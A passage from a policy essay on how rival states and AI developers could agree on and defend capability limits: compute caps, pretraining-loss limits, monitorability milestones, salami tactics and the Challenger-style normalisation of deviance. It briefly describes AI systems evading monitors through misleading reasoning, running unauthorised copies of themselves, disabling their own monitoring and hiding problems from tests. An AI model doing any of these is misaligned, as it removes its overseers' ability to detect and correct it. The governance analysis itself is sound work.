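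A limit on AI capability could work better, because the danger depends on the most capable model rather than on all models combined. One developer can cross such a limit alone, and the others may be able to tell which one did. But it is too late for some total bans. A rule of "no AI in AI research" would make companies abandon what they already do every day, whereas armies that agreed not to use gas weren't using it on each other at the time.

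### Tests for a candidate line

A line is more likely to work if it meets six conditions:

1. Both sides can see where it is and agree on what would count as crossing it.
2. It is below the lowest credible estimate of the danger threshold.
3. Each side can find out in time if the other has crossed it.
4. Developers can't easily get round it while obeying its wording.
5. It keeps its meaning as technology changes.
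6. Neither side has to give up so much that it would rather race.

Rivals can agree on a line without agreeing on the danger threshold. In the two-state example, the cautious state placed the threshold between 40 and 60, and the confident state placed it between 80 and 100. They could draw the line at 40, the highest level that both consider safe, though the confident state would still want something in return for stopping there.

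The checks don't have to be perfect either. In the version of the example where the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, each state has an expected value of 63 if both keep to a line at 30, and 57 if they race to 47. A state that secretly went to about 42 while its rival stayed at 30 could expect 66. If the rival found out in time and both then raced to 47, the cheating state's expected value would fall to 57. Cheating therefore leaves a state worse off on average if the rival has more than about a one-in-three chance of discovering it in time. If each point of lead were worth 3 instead of 1, the chance of discovery would have to be about even to deter cheating.

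### Compute caps

A cap on computing power is probably the easiest line to check. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and through security features in the chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty on these lines for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Countries would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so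 anyone cheating would need a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide.

It is less clear which number rivals would settle on. The most familiar is perhaps 10²⁶, which President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI and California used in its law on advanced models. A limit at that level would have restrained very little in 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve* (2026).

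Better methods also weaken a fixed cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ calculations could, in a little over four years, match a model that now needs 10²⁶. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would take two years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can tell what researchers are working on.

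Developers can also move computing power from training to use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining while companies were turning to models that give better answers by reasoning for longer. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run AI would cover part of that gap.

A cap of 10²⁴ is the most cautious of these options, but it also requires the largest sacrifice, because developers would have to stop training models of a size they already sell. A government that expects AI to decide its place in the world would need to be very frightened to accept this cap.

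### A bar on recursive self-improvement

A rule that no AI may build its successor without people is the closest thing in AI development to "no gas". It is discrete in principle, and developers could keep doing almost everything they do now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts the aim, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that uncertainty about alignment means developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

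The wording is easy to get round, however. A company could keep one employee who approves whatever the models propose and still say that people were involved. A stricter rule could list the decisions that people have to make, such as what a new model is trained to do, and require them to explain those decisions to an outside evaluator. A foreign government would find compliance hard to check without someone inside the company, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether people or models choose the experiments.

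The bar may also be too high, because rivals who wait until people are no longer involved in the research may already have lost control. Cotra expects that agents could soon run unauthorised copies of themselves inside an AI company, and this could happen while people still direct most of the research.

### A monitorability milestone

Developers could instead agree not to train more capable models until they can monitor them well enough. This line would track people's control over AI more closely than a limit on computing power would. If monitoring got worse, the line would become stricter, even if the models stayed the same.

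The milestone has to be concrete, or each developer will decide for itself when it has reached it. Suppose evaluators hide 300 acts of sabotage in a model's ordinary work and the monitors catch every one. The evaluators can then be about 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 1% of similar acts. Two rivals could agree on that threshold in advance. But the estimate holds only if the planted acts resemble what a model would really do. A developer could also train its model to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor without revealing much.

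It is hard to predict how long the milestone would delay development. The delay would be short if researchers found a better way to monitor models within a year, but it would amount to a permanent halt if they never found one. A government that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

### Traits and principles

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

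Banning a list of precursor traits is better than banning superintelligence alone, because people might recognise superintelligence only after somebody had built it. But most of these traits come in degrees, so officials and companies would argue about whether a model has one. If present models already have some of them, developers would have to roll back what they have built, which is much harder to secure than a halt. An American law also binds only American developers. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, and other countries could copy that ban more easily.

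Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is much less specific. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Almost any government could sign the Compact, because it requires little and doesn't define losing control. But as with the 2 °C target, no government could identify the day a rival broke it. The Compact could still be useful if negotiators later added a measurable limit. The G20 includes both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks would make any limit easier to enforce.

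### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

The most detailed public debate about a shared line began on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. This loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct next token (a word or part of a word).

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%. That seems a small gain for such a large change in ability.

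Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that loss therefore measures general intelligence, whether people or AI did the research. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be, and he expects monitoring to get worse at the same time. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

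That range may not be far away. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from the figures for 13 OpenAI models that the loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

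The measurement has some weaknesses. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own codebase, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. At the recent pace, a difference of 0.01 equals only about three weeks of progress, so even a small error could change whether a model counts as over the limit.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. As Constantin points out, they didn't propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check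 it or set a penalty for breaking it. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is harsh, since one can state a principle before choosing a number. But a focal point has to be specific, and rivals have no line to keep to until somebody proposes one.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and raising three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what models later learn through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

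| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be too.

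Kaplan also thinks developers could evade the limit and give up almost nothing. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to Ifeng's *OpenAI proposes a "speed limit sign" for AI* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a loss limit meant to keep developers below the danger threshold could also lower that threshold.

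Kaplan would add three measurements: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of research and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Four measurements would describe the danger better than one, but they are harder to negotiate, and a developer could dispute whichever one was about to stop it.

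Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to agree on a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments weren't hard. But they would still have to persuade a suspicious rival that each adjustment was fair.

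### How much a loss limit would slow progress

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI. It illustrates evasion with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model's loss would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had started training on a different objective, because the company could have good technical reasons.

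Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call an overhang. Under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies couldn't yet use. If a rival stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers compute caps partly for this reason. Larsen and colleagues would extend the limit to research on pretraining methods, but they support it even without that extension, because the added time is valuable unless the later jump does more harm. They also want a reasonable third party to act as judge.

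Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a limit would slow progress. He compared the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their base models' loss, a measure of how well they predict text. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a likely range of 35% to 75%.

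If this held everywhere, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. A developer a year away from some dangerous level would instead take about 23 months to reach it, with a likely range of 16 to 34 months. The delay would give safety researchers useful time, but development would continue.

Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and Kaplan's figures give a reason to doubt it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with almost no change in loss. If the two versions of the index use similar scales, that gain is more than three times Ivanov's annual rate. Reasoning models were new then, and the jump may not happen again. But companies under a limit would put most of their effort into whatever the limit didn't cover, so Ivanov's estimate of the delay is probably too optimistic.

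Outsiders could check a loss limit quite easily if an independent body kept a secret set of text and tested every company's base model on it. Many Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so anyone can already measure those models, as Ivanov did. American laboratories mostly keep theirs private, so the limit would be easier for Washington to verify than for Beijing unless American companies gave a trusted evaluator access to their models.

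### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's alternative, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would govern how fast and how carefully companies advance, without fixing a level at which they stop. It has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

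In November, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is a small first version of such a limit. The wait has some merit as a focal point, because "no use for research" is a clearer rule than "limited use", and evaluators inside the company could check compliance from its records. However, the rule covers only research aimed at improving capability, so the company could still use the model for safety research, and the two are often hard to separate. Fourteen days also isn't an obvious place to stop, so a rival could choose 10 or 5.

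Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that someone who doesn't know where the edge is should stop the car, and that Amodei is only slowing down a little. He supposes that six more generations of models could be enough to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add just 12 weeks.

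The comparison is fair if control would be lost suddenly and nobody can learn where the danger is. Driving slowly has some value if it lets researchers see further ahead or raise the threshold for losing control. But a speed limit still needs a stopping point, because developers who advance slowly for long enough will reach the edge.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei called for everyone to slow down while his company, Anthropic, was leading the race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Rivals have the same reason to be suspicious, because an equal slowdown preserves the leader's advantage. Evaluators who answer to a government or an international body would be more convincing than a promise from the leading company.

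### The White House accord

Six American companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with Trump on 29 September 2026, but it doesn't contain a line of this kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits would be internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

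These promises cover how companies check their own work, but they don't set a level of capability at which anyone has to stop. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

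The accord could still help companies agree on a line later. Altman has pointed out that the signatories promised to develop safety standards and best practices, and he sees a discussion of loss limits as part of that work. External auditors could measure loss or count computing power if the companies asked them to. But the accord doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in the same week, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The new US-China dialogue is a more likely starting point for a line that Beijing would also keep.

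### Whether a misplaced line is better than none

The most serious objection to an agreed line is that it may be above the danger threshold. Governments could then lose control of AI while complying fully with the agreement, and the agreement might make them feel safe until that happened.

In the two-state example, a line at 30 still leaves a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the threshold is below 30, the states are ruined with or without the line, since without it they would have raced to 47. If the threshold is above 47, they survive either way. If it is between 30 and 47, the line saves them both. A line that both states keep is therefore better than a correct one that neither can locate, as long as the line they keep is below the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

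A higher line can do harm, because a focal point can draw rivals up to it as well as hold them back. In the example, both states could also settle at any level above 47 if each expects the other to go there, and a well-known line at 60 could create that expectation. The risk would then rise to 60%, and each state's expected value would fall from 57 to 48. A loss limit of 0.70 could have a similar effect if companies and investors came to see it as the level that every serious laboratory ought to reach.

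False confidence can also undermine a line that is low enough. Suppose the agreement leads developers to monitor their models less carefully below 30 and to dismiss incidents there as harmless. If this raised the risk at 30 from 30% to more than about 37%, both states would be worse off than if they had raced. The margin is fairly small, so a line shouldn't replace the other precautions.

Negotiators can limit this danger by treating the line as a maximum, not as proof that development below it is safe. The agreement could require developers to stop below the line if certain danger signs appear, such as a model disabling its own monitoring. An assessor can watch how officials respond to the first serious incident below the line. If they cite the line as a reason not to investigate, the agreement is probably making things worse.

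## Preventing small steps from adding up to a crossing

Developers may cross an agreed line in steps so small that no single one seems worth a dispute. A government may do this deliberately to gain on a rival, or a laboratory may do it without anyone planning to.

### Slicing on purpose

Salami tactics means reaching a forbidden position through steps that are each too small to provoke a response. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), illustrates this with a child whose parents forbid going in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, which isn't quite being in it. Standing up gets no more of the child wet, so the child stands, then wades at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper. Before long, the parents are only asking the child to stay within sight.

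Parents and governments have the same difficulty, because nobody can spell out a commitment in every detail. A country won't start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across its border. Its promise to defend the border doesn't cover offences below some level, and neither side knows exactly what that level is. An intruder can find out by sending a patrol across and calling it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody does, the patrol sets a precedent and the next one can go further.

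*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) formally models what happens when one state changes the situation without its rival's consent, which is called a fait accompli. The rival then has to accept the change or retaliate, and it should accept if it would lose more by retaliating than the influence it could expect to save. Taking small steps this way is most attractive when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the change is hard to undo, the state loses little by taking the step, the rival doesn't fear further steps, and the state expects further gains.

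AI development meets most of these conditions. A laboratory can't unlearn a training method, and it can present almost any release as routine. But rivals already expect better models every few months, so they are likely to fear further advances.

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports political scientist Dan Altman's finding that, from 1918 to 2016, states gained territory through 112 land grabs and through 13 threats that made another state give up land. Altman's *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, in the Falklands, led to war, and no outside country ever fired a shot to defend a victim.

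These figures probably make slicing look safer than it would be in an AI race. The 112 land grabs are all gains, so they don't give a success rate. States also choose targets they don't expect anyone to fight for. War on the Rocks notes that most cases involved small islands, remote land or covert infiltration. A government might fight much harder over AI that it thought could dominate or destroy it. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest and finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

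### Why rivals don't believe a large threat

The two-state example shows why a severe punishment may not deter a small step. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and both states keep to a line at 30, where each can expect 63. Each has threatened to abandon the agreement and race to 47 if the other crosses the line. One state then moves to 31.

| Response to the move | Expected value for the responding state | Expected value for the state that moved |
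|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Match the step | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Race to 47 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

Racing to 47 would hurt the responding state far more than the step did, so its rival has no reason to believe a threat to do so. Matching the step is the best of these responses, and it leaves the rival slightly worse off than before it moved. A state therefore deters small steps better with a small response that is certain to follow than with a large one that might not.

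However, matching has a serious drawback because it also raises the danger. If a state thinks its rival will be slow to notice, it may take the step anyway for the temporary lead. After 17 matched steps like this, both states would be at 47, where they would have been without any agreement. Neither would have lost more than about half a point on any step.

Altman similarly warns that a credible threat to respond to a full invasion doesn't deter a small seizure, and that clear public warnings are "no panacea". He thinks a tripwire is often the best tool. The American garrison in Cold War West Berlin was a tripwire because Soviet forces couldn't have taken the city without fighting American soldiers.

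An AI agreement could use a tripwire that doesn't involve force, such as chip deliveries that stop automatically unless inspectors confirm compliance. Altman adds that setting up a tripwire can itself provoke a rival. Beijing might well regard foreign inspectors in its laboratories as spies, and Washington might too.

### Drifting without a plan

In January 1986 the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA came to accept this erosion, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

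The original design didn't allow for any erosion. When engineers first found some, they studied it, decided the joint could tolerate it, and kept flying. From then on they expected some damage. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likens this growing body of accepted experience to an "elastic waistband".

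The warnings were easy to misread at the time. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how flights with little or no damage followed flights with more, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Frequent damage began to look normal, while the most alarming cases seemed too unusual to happen again. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights, and gas reached the backup ring. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return, so they put off testing its effect.

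It was cold again on the eve of the Challenger launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers warned against flying but didn't have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe. By then, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to stop, when it should have been on those who wanted to launch.

Nobody had kept the erosion secret. NASA reviewed every flight beforehand in open, adversarial meetings, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and approved what those engineers had already accepted. AI companies could likewise publish every incident and still gradually accept more risk.

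The same thing happened with insulating foam, which often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers rated the loss less serious than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for fixing the problem until after two more flights. Columbia made the second of those flights in early 2003, and foam damage destroyed the shuttle.

Vaughan wrote the investigation board's chapter comparing the accidents, so the chapter isn't independent support for her theory. Accepted deviations are also easy to find after a disaster. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most of them didn't destroy anything. The theory explains how an organisation can miss a danger, but an assessor can't use it to identify which of today's accepted faults is dangerous.

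Small increases in risk could add up at a laboratory even under a rule that looks strict. Suppose its monitors miss 1% of the sabotage that evaluators plant in a model's work, and the rule lets each new model's miss rate be up to a fifth higher than the previous model's. After ten releases the monitors could be missing about 6%, even though every model had met the rule.

### What surviving earlier steps proves

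The next step can be riskier after a series of safe ones, although people tend to take such a record as evidence that the next step will be safe. If the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each safe step leaves fewer points where it could be. The risk of crossing it in the next 10 points is 10% at the start, 17% after a developer has safely reached 40, and 50% after the developer has safely reached 80.

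Other starting beliefs give different results:

| Starting belief | Risk of the first 10 points | Risk of the next 10 after reaching 40 safely | Risk of the next 10 after reaching 80 safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| There is a 50% chance of no threshold; otherwise as above | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Every 10 points carry a 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
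| Every 10 points carry a 2% risk or every 10 carry a 30% risk, with even odds at first | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Survival is reassuring in the last case because the developer doesn't know how dangerous its methods are, and each safe step makes the worse possibility less likely. An engineer testing a new type of engine is often in this position. But this reasoning requires later steps to resemble earlier ones, and AI may change in important ways as it advances. For example, safe experience with a model that can't hide its intentions provides little evidence about a model that can.

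In the case with a 50% chance of no threshold, a developer that reaches 80 safely should raise its belief that no threshold exists to 83%. Although it has good reason to feel more confident in general, its next step is riskier than its first.

All these figures assume that no harm stays hidden. Also, nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so any record people can examine will show no such catastrophe, however high the risk was.

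Even when survival is informative, ruling out a serious risk usually takes many trials. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 48%.

Small risks also add up. Ten steps with a 5% risk each carry a total risk of about 40%, and 20 such steps carry 64%. To keep the total risk over ten steps to about 10%, a developer has to keep the risk of each step to about 1%. A committee that approves every step because its risk is only 5% may never notice that it has accepted a total risk it would have rejected at the start.

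### How small steps would pass an AI limit

A limit on pretraining does not cover later gains from reinforcement learning, such as those of OpenAI's reasoning models. Users can then give the same model more computing power per question, so that it reasons for longer or tries several answers. Neither change produces a new base model to check against the limit.

Developers can also run more copies of a model. For example, about 700 agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Testing one agent alone would have revealed little about what the group could do. An increase from 700 agents to 900 might attract no attention, and neither would the next increase.

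If later training, longer reasoning and extra copies each make a system 30% more capable, and the gains multiply, the system becomes about 2.2 times as capable. An inspector who looked at only one of these changes would see a modest gain.

Internal use of a model is harder for outsiders to see than its release. If a limit applies only at release, the company can use the model for months beforehand, including for research on its successor. The most important decision may therefore come long before the limit applies.

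Finally, people can move the limit itself. A company may decide that an old test no longer measures the danger, or that a new safeguard justifies a higher threshold. It may be right in either case, as Canada may have been when it redefined the limit for northern cod. Redefinition is the hardest kind of small step to oppose because the company never breaks the rule in force.

### Whether limits should rise over time

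OpenAI's proposed limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Limits like these could reduce the temptation to cross a limit through a series of small steps. Companies that face a permanent limit have a strong incentive to look for ways around it, especially once safety research has made it seem outdated. If they know what they have to show before the limit rises, they can put that effort into safety instead.

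But a limit that everyone expects to rise is harder to defend. If negotiators have planned the next limit, the present one is no longer the only obvious place to stop, and a rival that passes it can claim to be only slightly early. Each increase also makes the next one look routine, just as each shuttle flight made the next flight look routine.

A limit tied to human ability could also rise over time, because people can do more when they use AI. If officials measure what people can do with AI's help, each better model raises the limit for its successor, and the limit may never stop anyone. Officials could avoid this by measuring people without AI, or by using human ability in a particular year as the baseline.

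Rising limits probably help if negotiators set the conditions for each increase before anyone reaches the limit, and if the limit can also fall, for example when monitoring gets worse. A limit that can only rise will tend to drift upwards even if everyone is honest, because nobody can reverse a mistaken increase. Negotiators should also cap the total risk from all the increases, since ten increases that each seem acceptable may be unacceptable together.

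### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against drift is to measure every model against a fixed starting point as well as against the last model. In the monitoring example, reviewers would compare the 6% with the original 1% and see a sixfold increase. Evaluators would have to keep the old models and tests in working order, and some old tests would become too easy to be useful. A fixed starting point can also lead reviewers to block harmless changes. If they replace the starting point, they should publish results against both the old and new ones for a while.

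To deter deliberate slicing, rivals can agree in advance on a response to each small step. In the two-state example, passing 25 could require a report, passing 28 a joint inspection, and passing 30 a cut in chip deliveries. The responses should be mild enough for governments to carry them out. A state gains only about half a point by moving from 30 to 31 alone, so a penalty worth one point would deter it even if its rival noticed only half of such moves. However, officials could no longer overlook an honest mistake, and a faulty measurement could trigger a real penalty. Developers may also stay just below each level.

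Schelling suggests a cruder way to defend commitments with vague details, which is to gain a reputation for occasionally reacting unnecessarily. Random audits could have a similar effect with less danger. If inspectors have an independent 20% chance of catching each small violation, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one out of ten. This makes small steps risky for developers, but companies must accept frequent inspections.

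If the burden of proof fell on whoever wants to go further, a developer would have to show that the next step was safe, and a lack of data would count against going ahead. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the burden was reversed, and engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. Requiring proof of safety would delay some useful systems, and large companies could afford the evidence more easily than small ones. Regulators would also have to limit how many times a company can submit a model. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, a company that submits it five times has a 41% chance of passing at least once.

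Outside evaluators can provide a fresh view, but Vaughan found that neither internal safety staff nor an external safety panel stopped the drift at NASA. The internal staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers. The panel was independent but inspected too rarely. AI evaluators therefore need secure funding, continuous access and enough computing power to run their own tests. To give them that access, companies would have to trust them with valuable secrets. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to accept what the staff accept, so some should rotate.

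Permissions can also expire. A company might get permission to use a model in AI research for six months, after which it would have to stop unless it made a new case for continuing. Customers and researchers would find it harder to plan, and an agency might renew permissions only because many people had come to depend on the model. NASA in effect renewed its permission before every flight, and reviewers still approved the O-rings. An expiry date is useful only if renewal requires new evidence and somebody is prepared to refuse it.

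### Signs that a line is failing

The shuttle accidents suggest several things for an assessor to look for:

- Reviewers compare each model only with the last one and rarely mention the original limit.
- Managers lower the rating of a problem without new tests. NASA downgraded the booster joint and removed it from its problem-reporting system in the month before the Challenger launch.
- Staff investigate similar incidents one at a time, so nobody is responsible for the pattern.
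- People treat an incident that did no lasting harm as proof of a safety margin.
- The deadline for a repair keeps moving to after the next release.
- Definitions change just as a limit is about to stop someone, and nearly always in the permissive direction.

Some of these signs were present in AI development by late 2026, though they have more than one explanation. For example, OpenAI announced a revision of its safety framework when Astra might have reached the highest level for cybersecurity, but it also tightened security. Anthropic had already weakened its promise to stop. An assessor could list every change to such policies and count how many loosened them. A long series of loosening changes is more worrying than a single one, which may be a sensible correction.

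### The case for going step by step

Small steps also let people study each model before building the next, repair faults while they are still minor, and give hospitals, banks and governments time to prepare their defences. A developer that made one large jump might first discover a problem in a system it could no longer correct.

The benefit can be large if there are warning signs. Suppose a developer wants to go from 0 to 40, and the threshold is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Before each step, the developer runs a test that has a 50% chance of giving a warning if the threshold is within the next 10 points. If the test gives a warning, the developer stops for good.

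| How the developer advances | Risk of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| One step of 40 points | 35% |
| Four steps of 10 points | 20% |
| Eight steps of 5 points | 11% |
| Any of these, if there are no warnings | 40% |

Eight steps are safer than four mainly because the developer usually gets two chances to see a warning. This assumes that the tests fail independently. If a model can hide the same problem from every test, the second chance doesn't help, and the risk with eight steps rises back to 20%.

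Going step by step therefore makes sense if warnings appear before the threshold, people have time to find them before the next step, and someone with the authority to stop is willing to use it. Developers also need to be able to return to an earlier model if a step goes badly. The shuttle programme had years of warnings and plenty of time between some flights, but it treated the warnings as a reason to continue. AI companies may have less time, because rivals can gain ground during a long pause. A laboratory that starts its next model before it has finished examining the last one risks another step without having learned much from the previous one.
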